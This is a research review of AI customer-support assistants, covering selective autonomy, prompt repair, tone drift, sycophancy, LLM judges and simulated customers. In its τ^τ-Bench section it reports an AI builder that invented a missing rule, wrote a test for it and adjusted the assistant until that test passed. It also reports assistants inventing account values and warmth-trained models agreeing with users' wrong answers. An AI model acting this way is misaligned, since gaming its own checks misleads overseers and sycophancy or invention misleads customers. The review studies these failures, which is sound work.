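The new assistant's actions improved, but its writing got worse. Its score for style and tone fell from 76.2 to 68.5, and it repeated itself more. Errors in attributing facts about the customer's account rose from 0.12% to 6.19%, partly because the writing model failed to cite facts it had used correctly and partly because it filled gaps with values it had not received.

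### Acting alone only on likely successes

An operator can also let the assistant act alone only when it is likely to be right, an approach called selective autonomy. In T-Tech's system, described by Borovkov and colleagues, one model proposes the next action and another, the critic, estimates whether a human agent would accept it. The software carries out the action if the estimate is above a threshold; otherwise a human agent takes over, and the system can resume from wherever the agent leaves the case. The critic learned from human agents' decisions at an earlier stage, when they accepted or corrected each important suggestion.

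Suppose the airline's assistant handles 800 of 1,000 cases correctly. If a critic can pick out 500 cases of which 97% are correct, and human agents handle the rest, customers see 15 of the assistant's errors instead of 200. A higher threshold would reduce the errors further but send more cases to human agents. The assistant is no better than before, so the benefit depends entirely on how well the critic separates good actions from bad ones.

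T-Tech sets its threshold so that human agents would accept a target share of the important actions that go through, for example 90%. This target is stricter than it sounds for a bank, because human agents also reject good suggestions. Borovkov and colleagues found that 37.2% of rejections reflected personal preference or optional steps. As at Airbnb, the system did worse on wording than on actions. While human agents still reviewed every important suggestion, they accepted 86.7% of proposed clicks and 91.7% of proposed transfers, but only 50.8% of proposed messages.

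### Repairing the prompt or the model

Step-tracking programs and critics limit the harm from a badly written prompt without improving it. Chaitanya and Gundakaram (2026), in *PRISM*, instead keep the rules in the prompt and automate testing and rewriting them. They studied 35 assistants that businesses run on the platform of their employer, Yellow.ai, and sorted the failures of the original prompts into four classes. In 34% of failures, the assistant skipped a required tool call, such as an identity check. In 28%, it collapsed several steps into one, for example by sending a customer to a human agent without trying the steps that might have solved the problem. It broke an explicit rule in 22% and took steps in the wrong order in 16%. Missing and misplaced steps made up 78% of the failures, the kind that a step-tracking program should prevent.

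PRISM starts from a plain description of what the assistant should do. A language model turns this into test cases, each with a script of customer messages, invented tool results and a list of conditions for passing. The system runs the conversations, an LLM judge marks them, and another call to the model finds the part of the prompt responsible for each failure and rewrites it. The cycle repeats until every test passes. When Chaitanya and Gundakaram let the model rewrite the whole prompt each time, it often fixed the failed tests but broke others, so they restricted it to the faulty passages. An engineer typically took 2.1 days to produce a working prompt and PRISM took 27 minutes, though the engineer stopped when satisfied and PRISM stopped when its own tests passed.

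The paper also reports "99% production reliability". Chaitanya and Gundakaram reran each assistant's tests daily for three weeks, and 728 of the 735 runs had no failures. The tests were the same simulated conversations that PRISM had used to repair the prompts, and the customer's lines stayed the same whatever the assistant replied. The figure therefore measures how consistently the repaired prompts passed those tests, not how often live customers were well served.

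Chaitanya and Gundakaram conclude that models are capable enough but businesses lack good methods for writing prompts. Tripathi and colleagues, also at Yellow.ai, blame the models. PRISM's results show that better wording can remove many failures without changing the model, at least on known test cases.

In *CARE*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) used a Meituan system of the same name to replace GPT-5.4 in food-delivery support with a much smaller model of their own. An outside model inspects live conversations around the clock, and each suspected failure is independently reviewed. The system then decides whether the fault lay with the support model or with a procedure, a tool or the surrounding software, rather than assuming that the prompt was at fault. The people responsible for a faulty procedure or tool correct it. If the support model was at fault, the system cuts the conversation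 off at the first wrong decision, works out a better one and trains the model on it. Before release, a new version must pass tests built from the current procedures, do well in a comparison using live customers and be approved by a person.

Over five rounds, the share of simulated test conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. In live use, customer satisfaction started 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4's and ended 1.7 points above it. The first version completed many more simulated cases than the untrained model it came from but also had more confirmed failures, so an operator that counted only completed cases would have missed the increase in failures. One alternative training method taught the model to hand off almost immediately, and it then passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases.

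CARE needs a powerful outside model, a large volume of conversations and staff who can repair procedures, so few operators could copy all of it.

### Customers who wander and rules that are wrong

Petra might give her booking reference, ask about a checked bag and agree to a refund in one message. A program that expects one thing at a time may ignore the question about the bag or ask for something she has already said. Dennis and colleagues describe a step-by-step travel assistant that asked the same question three times before it offered any options. JourneyBench is unlikely to reveal this weakness, because its flow charts contain no loops and its simulated customers are told to follow the intended path. Kang and colleagues reduce the problem by storing the progress of each open request separately, so that a question about a bag does not erase progress on a refund.

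Code also applies a mistaken rule every time. If a programmer at the airline implements rule 3 as a check that the flight's status is "cancelled", the program will refuse a refund to Ines, whose flight moved by nine hours, and to everyone else in her position. A model might at least hand her to a human agent. The program's error is easier to find and correct because it is more consistent, but it affects every customer in that position until someone fixes it. Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that their design depends on an accurate model of the business's rules, which is hard to build when those rules are changing or poorly documented. Kang and colleagues warn that a flow chart written by a language model can copy mistakes from the policy or add restrictions that the policy does not contain.

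### Finding out what the rules are

In most of these studies, the assistant's builders already had a complete procedure. A real business may keep part of its policy in a handbook, part in old emails and part in a supervisor's memory. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems that write software can recover the rules from such sources and build an assistant that follows them. Each system received documents, transcripts, spreadsheets or recordings, and in some tasks could also question a simulated client who knew rules that the records left out. The finished assistant then served simulated customers whom its builder had never seen.

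The best builder, Claude Opus 5, produced assistants that passed 23.9% of these conversations, while assistants built by an expert who already knew the rules passed 82.2%. Claude's assistants passed 72.8% of the retail conversations but only 5.9% of the banking ones, and the average was low partly because 35 of the 53 building tasks were in banking. The banking records contain nearly 3,000 separate facts. On the tasks that covered the whole bank, the AI builders searched about 1,700 files for keywords and opened fewer than 80 of them.

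The builders also rarely asked the client questions. Where the client held 20 to 25 of the requirements, no builder asked more than four. Builders that asked nothing produced assistants with an average score of 0.16, compared with 0.50 for those that asked at least four questions. One builder searched three times for a memo about a minimum funding amount, then gave up and delivered the assistant without the amount, although the client would have supplied it ($2,500) if asked. Another could not find a document cited in the records, so it invented the document's rule, wrote that rule into its own test and adjusted the assistant until the test passed. Automatic repair like PRISM's has the same weakness, because tests written from incomplete requirements cannot detect the missing ones.

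Structure still helped when a builder was prompted to add it. In one telecom experiment, Shi and colleagues added one line advising the builder to sort customers by type of request and review tool calls, and the score rose from 31% to 67%. Without that line, 92% of builders chose a single model calling tools in a loop.

In *FDE-Gym*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the difficulty of finding the rules from the difficulty of building the system. Their 95 tasks come from real projects in 18 sectors, and only some involve customer service. A score of 0 means the business is no better off than before, and 1 means the solution matches an expert's. Each question to the customer's staff lowers the score, as do other demands on their time. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average of 0.56. On the 20 original tasks, the three leading models scored between 0.73 and 0.82 when the instructions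 contained all the rules. When the models had to discover the rules, their scores fell by an average of 0.28, partly because they had to ask more questions. Making the request vague or misleading as well reduced their scores by only another 0.04.

Knowing the rules was not enough, however. Claude Opus 5.5 obtained every key fact from the staff in 23 tasks, but its system achieved at least 80% of the expert solution's improvement in only 10 of them. The expert in *τ^τ-Bench* knew the answers in advance, and Yang and colleagues are still collecting results from human experts who start with the same incomplete requests, so it is unclear how much better a human developer would do with the same records.

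## Whether tone can be set by instruction, and what it costs

Rule 6 of the invented airline's policy tells the assistant to be calm and brief. Software can block the refund tool until a date of birth matches, but it can't check the airline's database to see whether a message was calm. Adding structure elsewhere in the system doesn't necessarily help, since Airbnb's assistant wrote worse after its redesign. An operator that wants a particular tone has to ask for it in words, then test whether the model maintains that tone and whether doing so changes its answers.

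### Turning adjectives into checks

Suppose the airline expands rule 6 to "calm, brief, no false sympathy". Reasonable people would disagree about what that rules out, so the airline has to decide what counts as a breach. A program can count some breaches, but a person or an LLM judge has to read the replies to find others.

| Instruction | What a program can count | What a reader has to judge |
|---|---|---|
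| Calm | Exclamation marks, capitals, emoji | Whether the reply answers anger with anger, or plays down a real problem |
| Brief | Words per reply | Whether the reply leaves out something the customer needs |
| No false sympathy | Listed phrases, such as "I know exactly how you feel" | Whether an apology fits what happened |

The counts are easy to run and give the same result every time, but a reply can pass all of them and still be rude. "No false sympathy" leaves the most to decide. "I'm sorry we cancelled your flight" is an apology the airline owes Petra. "I'm heartbroken for you" claims a feeling, and most people would call that false coming from software. "I understand how frustrating this is" falls between the two, and the airline has to decide whether it's allowed before anyone can grade it. A better model can't make that decision for the airline, just as it can't supply the missing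 definition of a cancellation in rule 3.

The airline also has to check style separately from substance. A plain reply to Petra might be "We cancelled your flight, so you can have the full 140 euros back on your card. Shall I go ahead?" A gushing one might spend two paragraphs sympathising about her trip before making the same offer and asking the same question. These replies differ only in style. If the gushing reply also promises the money "in no time", the substance has changed, because rule 4 says five to seven business days. Making a reply shorter can also change its substance if the model drops the request for Petra's consent.

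In *CONVODRIFT*, Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues (2026) generated 15,727 conversations in which a user asks for a short text, such as an email or a tweet, and then for five revisions, some of which change the tone. A program estimated the average similarity in meaning between the first and last versions at 0.85 out of 1. On a measure of shared wording, successive versions scored 0.61 when the user hadn't asked for a new tone and 0.43 when the user had. So a change of tone can replace much of the wording while keeping most of the meaning.

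Such a similarity score is too coarse for refunds, since it barely distinguishes a reply that offers 40 euros from one that offers 140. The airline would do better to list the facts and questions each reply must contain and check for those directly.

Tone adherence is how closely replies keep to the requested manner over the whole conversation. An average can hide a bad lapse, for example if nine replies are plain and the tenth gushes just after the customer mentions a death. The airline therefore needs to know how many conversations contain no breach. It should also compare early replies with late ones to detect drift, a gradual move away from instructed behaviour as a conversation goes on.

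### Cold replies that grow warmer

*The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (Reani, Zhang and Tian, 2026) measured how long an instructed tone lasts. A language model wrote 100 scripts, each with 100 user messages, on entertainment, finance, medicine or mental health. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered every script three times, once with no tone instruction, once with a system prompt asking for sarcasm and once with one asking for coldness. This produced 90,000 replies. The cold prompt told the model to be helpful but to sound like a machine, with a "strictly formal and emotionally neutral tone", and included three sample dialogues.

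An LLM judge scored every reply from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The relevant ones for coldness were empathic language and how human the assistant seemed, and for sarcasm they were harm, negative emotion and inappropriate communication. Reani and colleagues then calculated the distance between each reply and the same model's reply to the same message without a tone instruction. A distance of zero would mean the instruction no longer had any effect.

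| Model | Cold, early | Cold, late | Sarcastic, early | Sarcastic, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.71 | 1.96 | 2.78 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.61 | 2.12 | 2.84 | 1.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.97 | 2.51 | 3.80 | 3.65 |

The instructions clearly worked at the start. All three cold assistants then grew warmer, but late in the conversation they still kept between 72% and 85% of the early distance. Sarcasm faded much more in two of the models, which lost around 60% of the distance, and hardly at all in Gemini. The sarcastic prompt asked the model to try to annoy the user, which developers train their models not to do. The airline's request for calm and brevity is more like the cold prompt.

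The change in DeepSeek's cold replies explains only part of the shrinking distance between its cold and ordinary replies. Over 100 messages, the cold replies gained 0.82 points on both empathic language and human-likeness, but the distance shrank by 1.15 points, so the ordinary replies probably became cooler by about a third of a point. An operator that looked only at the distance would overstate how far its assistant had strayed from the instruction.

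A conversation about a refund rarely lasts 100 messages. If DeepSeek's cold replies warmed at a steady rate, ten replies would add less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The subject may matter more than the length. Over 100 messages, the distance for the cold assistants shrank by 1.29 points in mental health and 0.92 in medicine, but by about 0.6 in finance and entertainment. Most of the airline's conversations resemble those about finance. Colm, who asks for an exception because his mother is in hospital, brings up the sort of subject on which the cold assistants warmed fastest.

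None of the three models was among the strongest available when the experiment ran in April 2026, and a newer one might hold a tone better. The user's messages were also scripted, so the next one stayed the same even if the assistant had just mocked the user. A real person might have objected, mocked it back or left, which would have changed the rest of the conversation. As conversations grew, the software dropped older messages from the model's input, which may have removed some of the model's own earlier examples of the tone.

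The human-likeness scores are also questionable. DeepSeek-V3 rated the replies, and its human-likeness scores differed from the average of five human raters by 2 points, more than any change in the cold replies. Its scores for empathic language differed from the human average by only 0.4 points. The rise in empathic language, between 0.48 and 0.82 points, is therefore better evidence of drift.

### Whether drift levels off

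Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift eventually levels off and that reminders can lower the level it reaches. They measure drift by how far a model's probabilities for the next piece of text diverge from GPT-4.1's. In one task, models rewrote a passage over eight turns while the user pressed for something chattier. Fixed rules called for three bullet points, a formal academic tone and 100 to 200 words. In the other, models played the customer in τ-bench.

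In both tasks, divergence went up and down but did not climb steadily. To describe this, Dongre and colleagues fitted a simple equation to the rewriting task:

change in divergence = a + b × current divergence.

If b is negative, the divergence tends to fall after a high reading and rise after a low one. The equilibrium is the divergence at which the expected change is zero, which is −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so the equilibrium was 20.4. When the experimenters restated the rules on the third and sixth turns, the equilibrium fell to 17.6, but for the larger Llama 3.1 70B it rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

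A negative b is weaker evidence of a pull towards equilibrium than it seems. If the readings varied around a fixed average, each unrelated to the one before, an unusually high reading would still tend to be followed by a lower one, and b would be about −1. In three of the six fits, b is within 0.05 of −1. In another it is −2.44, which taken literally would mean ever wider swings. The results are good evidence that these models did not get steadily worse over eight turns, but they don't establish that anything would keep an assistant's tone stable over 100 turns.

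In the τ-bench task, reminders of the customer's goal on the fourth and seventh turns reduced divergence by 6% to 12%. An LLM judge's average rating of how well the replies fitted the customer's profile and goal rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4. The gain is worthwhile, but it came from keeping simulated customers to their goals, which is a different task from keeping an assistant to a tone.

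The two studies can both be right. Reani and colleagues fitted straight lines to 100 replies, which shows the overall change but not whether most of it came early before levelling off. Dongre and colleagues looked at much shorter conversations, closer to the length of a support chat, and found that drift accumulated little or not at all. So for most of the airline's customers, drift in tone is probably a small problem compared with a tone that is wrong from the first reply.

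For longer conversations, the airline's software could restate rule 6 every few messages. This would add almost no expense, but the airline should test it on its own model, since the reminders did not help Llama 3.1 70B in the rewriting task. Models can often still state a rule while breaking it, so reminders that work may do so by placing the instruction close to the latest message rather than by restoring lost information.

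### What warmth costs

Many operators want a warm assistant. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether making a model warmer also makes it less accurate. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions, through signs of trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability.

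The researchers took 1,617 real conversations that people had donated, containing 3,667 replies from ChatGPT. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in a warmer style while preserving its exact meaning and accuracy, and compared a sample of 50 rewrites with the originals. They then trained five finished models further on the rewritten replies, a process called fine-tuning. The models were GPT-4o and four open models with between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). To check that the training had worked, the researchers used an automatic measure of whether text sounds more like a friend than a stranger, and human raters agreed that the new replies were warmer.

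Each original model and its warm version then answered the same 500 questions from each of three tests, on general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, and the same 125 from a fourth test on conspiracy theories. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human ones.

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test. Training them to be warmer raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 in general knowledge. Ibrahim and colleagues estimated an average increase of 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and tests.

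They also added a personal remark to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When the user deferred to the model or admired it, the gap narrowed to 5.24 points. In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals' in this version, and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. Agreeing with users whether or not they are right is known as sycophancy.

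The abstract gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points, well above the average of 7.43. The article does not derive this range, but the two figures evidently describe different things. The average pools five models and four tests and covers only plain questions, with nothing added. On these questions, the increase was below 10 points in every test. The averages reach 10 only when the user is sad or suggests a wrong answer. An increase near 30 must come from particular models under the worst conditions. For an operator, 7.43 is the better estimate for an ordinary question, and about 12 for a question from someone who is upset and mistaken.

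Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to what the training is meant to change, so the researchers ran several controls. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so an operator that ran only these tests would have missed the problem.

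The most informative control was a set of cold models. The researchers fine-tuned three of the five models on the same conversations, but with replies that GPT-4o had made direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Something in the warm style therefore caused the errors, rather than fine-tuning itself, though Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth.

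This is good news for the airline, because "calm, brief, no false sympathy" closely describes the cold style. Brevity itself may slightly increase errors. Across the models, replies that were 100 characters longer had error rates about 0.3 points lower, though this is only a correlation. The warm replies were shorter than the originals on average, but the increase in errors from warmth fell only slightly, to 6.99 points, after adjusting for length.

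### From quiz questions to a support desk

Most operators set the tone through the system prompt and do no training. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested this approach, giving three of the original models a system prompt with the same warmth instructions they had used to rewrite the training replies. The effects were smaller and varied more between models and tests, but they did not always disappear. When users suggested wrong answers, performance fell by up to 14 points for one of the open models and up to 12 for another. A line such as "be warm and friendly" is therefore less risky than training, but an operator should still test it.

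The full effect is more relevant to operators that fine-tune their own models, often small ones to save money, as T-Tech did with a version trained for style. If the training examples are all pleasant and none shows the assistant politely contradicting a customer, the model may learn to agree with customers as well as to be pleasant. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest including examples of warm but honest disagreement, like that of skilled therapists, though nobody has yet shown that this keeps a model both warm and honest.

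The models in the study also had to answer from memory, while the airline's assistant can read the ticket type and the flight's status in the record. A friendly tone is less likely to make it misread a record than misremember a fact. The results on sycophancy apply more directly. Someone who writes "I'm so upset about this, and I'm sure basic tickets are refundable if you're ill" is combining sadness with a false belief, much as the experimenters did. Ibrahim and colleagues caution that such messages may be rare in practice, so their tests may overstate the risk. That is plausible for general use, but people often contact an airline because something has upset them, and many have their own idea of what the airline owes them.

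All five models date from 2024, and the companies that train the newest models have since had time to work on sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues note that one company had to withdraw an update to its chatbot's personality because of it. The flattery in *EUDAIMONIA* and the unchecked corrections in PersonaChatBench suggest that the problem persists. However, PersonaChatBench did not vary the assistant's warmth, so it cannot show whether a friendly prompt would have made the sycophancy worse.

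To test whether the tone instruction adds errors, the airline could take 200 refund questions that its policy clearly answers and write each in two ways, one plain and the other from an upset customer who asserts the wrong answer. It would then run both versions with and without the instruction and compare the errors. If the instruction adds errors only for the upset customers, an average over ordinary questions would hide most of the increase, and a test with only polite, well-informed customers would miss it entirely.

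### Whether anyone can grade tone

Operators cannot read every conversation, so they rely on LLM judges to check whether a tone instruction is working. At the British bank NatWest, an assistant asks customers about suspected fraud, scams and disputed payments and sends each case to the right team. In *Helping Customers in Distress*, the bank's experts talked to the assistant and answered yes-or-no questions about its empathy, compliance, accuracy and other qualities. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions, but it agreed with the experts on empathy in only about 60% of cases, and about as often on whether the conversation might frustrate a customer.

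On a yes-or-no question, 60% agreement may be no better than chance. If the experts find 70% of conversations empathetic and the judge picks 70% at random, both would say yes in 49% of cases and both would say no in 9%, so they would agree in 58%. The 76% to 92% agreement on objective criteria is also somewhat less impressive than it looks, because two sides that each say yes 90% of the time would agree in 82% of cases by chance. Percentages of agreement are hard to interpret without knowing how often each side said yes.

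Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders agree beyond what would be expected by chance. It is 0 when they agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kotalawala and colleagues compared an LLM judge with the majority view of three people, and report kappas of 0.89 for whether a user had asked for a change of tone and 0.93 for whether the new text was more formal or more casual. Reani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between their judge's scores for empathic language and human scores.

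These results seem to contradict NatWest's, but the graders in these studies had an easier task. Most people can tell a formal email from a casual one. Of the replies that Reani and colleagues gave their raters, a third came from an assistant meant to sound like a machine and another third from one meant to be irritating. At NatWest, every conversation came from an assistant instructed to be respectful, so the graders had to detect finer differences. Operators usually have to do the same. An LLM judge would probably notice if the airline's assistant turned sarcastic, but it might not detect that a revised prompt had made the replies slightly more patronising.

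Graders can also disagree about what counts as drift. Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, studied a voice assistant that led 80 people aged 65 to 80 through sessions on memory, mood, exercise and social life. In that study, drift meant departing from the session plan, for example by giving advice in a session meant only to assess the person. Grading this kind of drift is similar to grading tone, because in both cases the grader must notice that a pleasant and coherent reply is not the kind the designers wanted.

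The researchers had a language model label every reply and compared its labels with human ones, using a coefficient that equals 1 when two graders find the same rate of drift in every session. The coefficient was only 0.22 on 36 sessions and 0.67 in a separate check of 12, but both figures are very uncertain with so few sessions. In the smaller check, people marked 30 replies as drift. The model marked 15 of those 30 and no others, so it raised no false alarms but missed half of the cases. An operator that used such a judge to count lapses would get a figure that was far too low, but could still use it to find examples.

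Agreement was better on whether the assistant had delivered each required part of a session. For the two kinds of required content, the coefficients were 0.82 and 0.74 in the smaller check and 0.67 and 0.59 in the larger one. Viranda and colleagues therefore treat their findings about drift as exploratory and rely mainly on those about the required parts. Asking narrower questions may also help with grading tone. Two graders are more likely to agree on whether a reply claims to share the customer's feelings than on whether it is empathetic. The airline would still need people to read a sample of conversations, particularly those with distressed customers, as NatWest's researchers recommend for their own assistant.

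Even perfect agreement with the bank's experts would not show that customers felt the same way, because the experts were judging how a distressed person might react and none of them had just lost money to a scam.

### How much users mind

In *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026), 776 people each spoke to one of seven voice assistants for up to ten minutes and then rated it. Some chatted freely, some discussed a set topic such as a diet plan, and others had a practical task such as booking a flight. Of the 741 people who left comments, 621 expressed some dissatisfaction. A language model sorted their complaints into 25 categories, and a comment could belong to several.

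| Complaint | Share of dissatisfied users |
|---|---|
| Robotic or unnatural speech | 42.8% |
| Failure to carry out the task | 23.7% |
| Slow response | 23.0% |
| Stilted conversation | 18.8% |
| Too much detail | 17.2% |
| Misunderstood what the user wanted | 13.2% |
| Tone or interpersonal manner | 2.6% |
| Too agreeable | 2.3% |

Of the dissatisfied users, 56.7% complained of robotic speech, stilted conversation or too much detail. The model classed complaints from only 16 people as being about tone. Tone may matter more than that count suggests, because the categories overlap and customers rarely describe a conversation in the terms of a company's style guide. Some of the people who found an assistant robotic said it was too formal or seemed to be reading from a book, which an operator would call a problem of tone.

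Much of the complaint about robotic speech concerned sound, such as a flat voice with no changes of pace. A system prompt would not fix that if a separate program turns the text into speech, and the problem does not arise in a text chat. Stilted conversation and excessive detail are also problems in text. Users objected to numbered lists, repetition and long answers to simple questions.

What users complain about also differs from what drives their satisfaction. Across individual conversations, overall satisfaction correlated at 0.78 with how effectively the assistant helped with the task, 0.77 with the quality of its answers, and 0.63 with its naturalness, the lowest correlation among the four qualities users rated. Naturalness still mattered, but users apparently tolerated a good deal of stiffness when their task succeeded.

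A comparison of two assistants supports the same conclusion. The first used GPT-4o mini with separate programs to recognise and produce speech, while the second used a version of GPT-4o mini that handles sound directly. Half of the first assistant's dissatisfied users called it robotic, compared with 40% of the second's. Yet the first had a higher average satisfaction score, at 4.51 out of 6 compared with 3.69. The second had glitches and changed voice partway through more often, and Gan and colleagues conclude that reliability mattered more than naturalness.

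The participants were paid volunteers with nothing at stake. They were urged to be critical and earned a small bonus for detailed comments, so the number of complaints is weak evidence of how often real customers would complain. A customer waiting for a refund may also care less about a stilted reply than someone who has agreed to chat for ten minutes. One participant wrote, "I would have liked maybe a little side chatter." An airline that tells its assistant to be brief will disappoint that person, but about one in six of the dissatisfied users had the opposite complaint.

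## How simulated customers differ from real ones

An operator could test its assistant by paying 1,000 people to play customers, but it would have to pay them again after every change to the prompt. A language model can simulate all 1,000 overnight, then simulate the same customers again to test the next version. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that 100 usable conversations cost $205.20 with GPT-5.6 Sol as the simulated user and 11 cents with a small model trained for the purpose.

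Simulated customers can differ from real ones in ways that don't affect the assistant's performance. For example, they don't need to make typing errors if such errors never affect how well the assistant does. But for test results to carry over to real service, the assistant has to succeed about as often with simulated customers as with real ones, and on the same requests. Otherwise, the operator will spend its time on the wrong faults. This should hold for every large group of customers the operator serves. An operator choosing between two assistants also needs the one that does better in the test to do better in service. In early 2026, two research groups checked some of these conditions by replacing τ-bench's simulated users with people.

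### People in the simulator's place

For a study at Carnegie Mellon University, Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants read a τ-bench brief, played the customer it described in a chat with an assistant running on GPT-5.2, and filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all 165 retail and airline tasks, producing 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same assistant, policies, tools and grading.

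The assistant passed 63.6% of the tasks with people as customers. It passed more with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, and 77.8% with the most favourable one. An operator that relied on that simulator would expect about 22 failures in every 100 conversations, but would get about 36 with people.

Four of the 31 models were specially trained to imitate users or human behaviour, and the assistant did worse with all four than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions. If a simulated customer forgets to ask for an exchange, the assistant fails the task however well it behaves, so a low score does not by itself show that a simulator is realistic.

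### The same request from a person and a model

In one retail task, a person and GPT-4o each played a customer who wants to return an air purifier. Their opening messages were nearly the same, except that GPT-4o began with "Hi there!" They differed once the assistant asked for a name, a postcode and an order number. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the name and postcode in full sentences and added that it did not remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three messages, while the person took eight, including a failed identity check and an "I am not sure" when the assistant asked which order to return.

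Other simulated customers put far more into the opening message than real customers do. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the simulated customer gives a full name, an email address, an order number and the order date, where a person would typically write, "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". After the shorter message, the assistant has to ask for the missing details, and each question is another chance for a misunderstanding.

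People kept 29.0% of their messages to three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o when it played the customer. They used polite words such as "please" in 15.3% of messages, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, sometimes theatrically. In one conversation, its customer could not remember which email address was on the account and wrote, "maybe I'm cursed with bad luck today!"

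People were blunter than simulated customers when something went wrong. After the assistant brought up the wrong flight booking, one participant wrote "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. In the same task, GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right trip and agreed to add three bags to a different booking in the meantime.

### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine such comparisons into the User-Sim Index, which scores how closely a simulator matches people from 0 to 100. The index is a simple average of six components. Four cover behaviour: communication style, how much information customers give and when, how they ask for or give clarification, and how they react to errors. The other two cover how often the assistant succeeds and how the customer rates it afterwards.

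Each behavioural component averages several measured features. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H),

which is 100 when the two values are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For polite words, GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0), or about 48. For very short messages it scores only 7.

The fifth component is 100 minus the calibration error. To calculate this error, Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty. At each level, they take the absolute difference between the assistant's success rate with the simulator and its success rate with people. They then average these differences, weighted by the number of tasks at each level. For the sixth component, the simulator answers the same survey as the participants, and the score is lower the further its ratings are from theirs.

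The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Comparing one group of participants with another gave a score of 92.7, which is a realistic ceiling for simulators. More capable models did not reliably score higher, except among OpenAI's models. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

| Customer | User-Sim Index | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
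| Another group of people | 92.7 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | 10.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 8.1 |

The right-hand column is the most useful one for an operator that mainly wants to know how often its assistant will succeed, and the order there is quite different from the order on the index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced the success rates as closely as a second group of people did, although its index was among the lowest. This hardly affects the index, because calibration is only one of its six components and most simulators' errors lie between 8 and 19 points. Two groups of people differ by 8.1 points, so much of a typical simulator's error is no larger than the ordinary variation between groups.

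The behavioural components have weaknesses too. They rely on lists of words and phrases, and the error-reaction component counts frustrated or accusing language anywhere in the conversation, even if the assistant made no mistake. Because the components compare averages, a simulator whose customers are all mildly polite could match a population in which some people are very polite and others are rude, though the rude ones may be much harder for an assistant to serve.

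Telling the simulator to act more like a person did not solve the problem. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, compared with 6% for people, and showed even less emotion. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

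### Customers' opinions and the grader's

Simulated customers also gave more positive reviews. When GPT-5.1 filled in the survey, it rated the assistant 1.11 points more human-like than people did, on a three-answer scale with a range of two points. It was also much more likely to say it would use the assistant again, but it rated task success slightly lower than people did.

The participants often disagreed with τ-bench's own grader too. Of the conversations the grader failed, they considered 70.6% successful, and of those it passed, they considered a third unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the test's answer keys, and some from participants who believed a false confirmation because they could not see the final database. In either case, the grader's score is a poor guide to whether customers will consider a conversation successful.

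### A study across dialects and countries

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026) asked whether simulated users represent some groups of people better than others. They first kept GPT-4o as the assistant on all 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The assistant's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company could therefore report an improvement of nearly nine percentage points without changing its assistant. The newer model may be better at playing a customer, or it may have seen the public test tasks during training.

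For the comparison with people, the researchers ran every retail task five times with GPT-4o as both customer and assistant. They sorted the tasks by success rate into six levels of difficulty, from 0% to 100%, and chose three from each level, 18 in all. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each did four of these tasks with the GPT-4o assistant, two from the three harder levels and two from the three easier ones.

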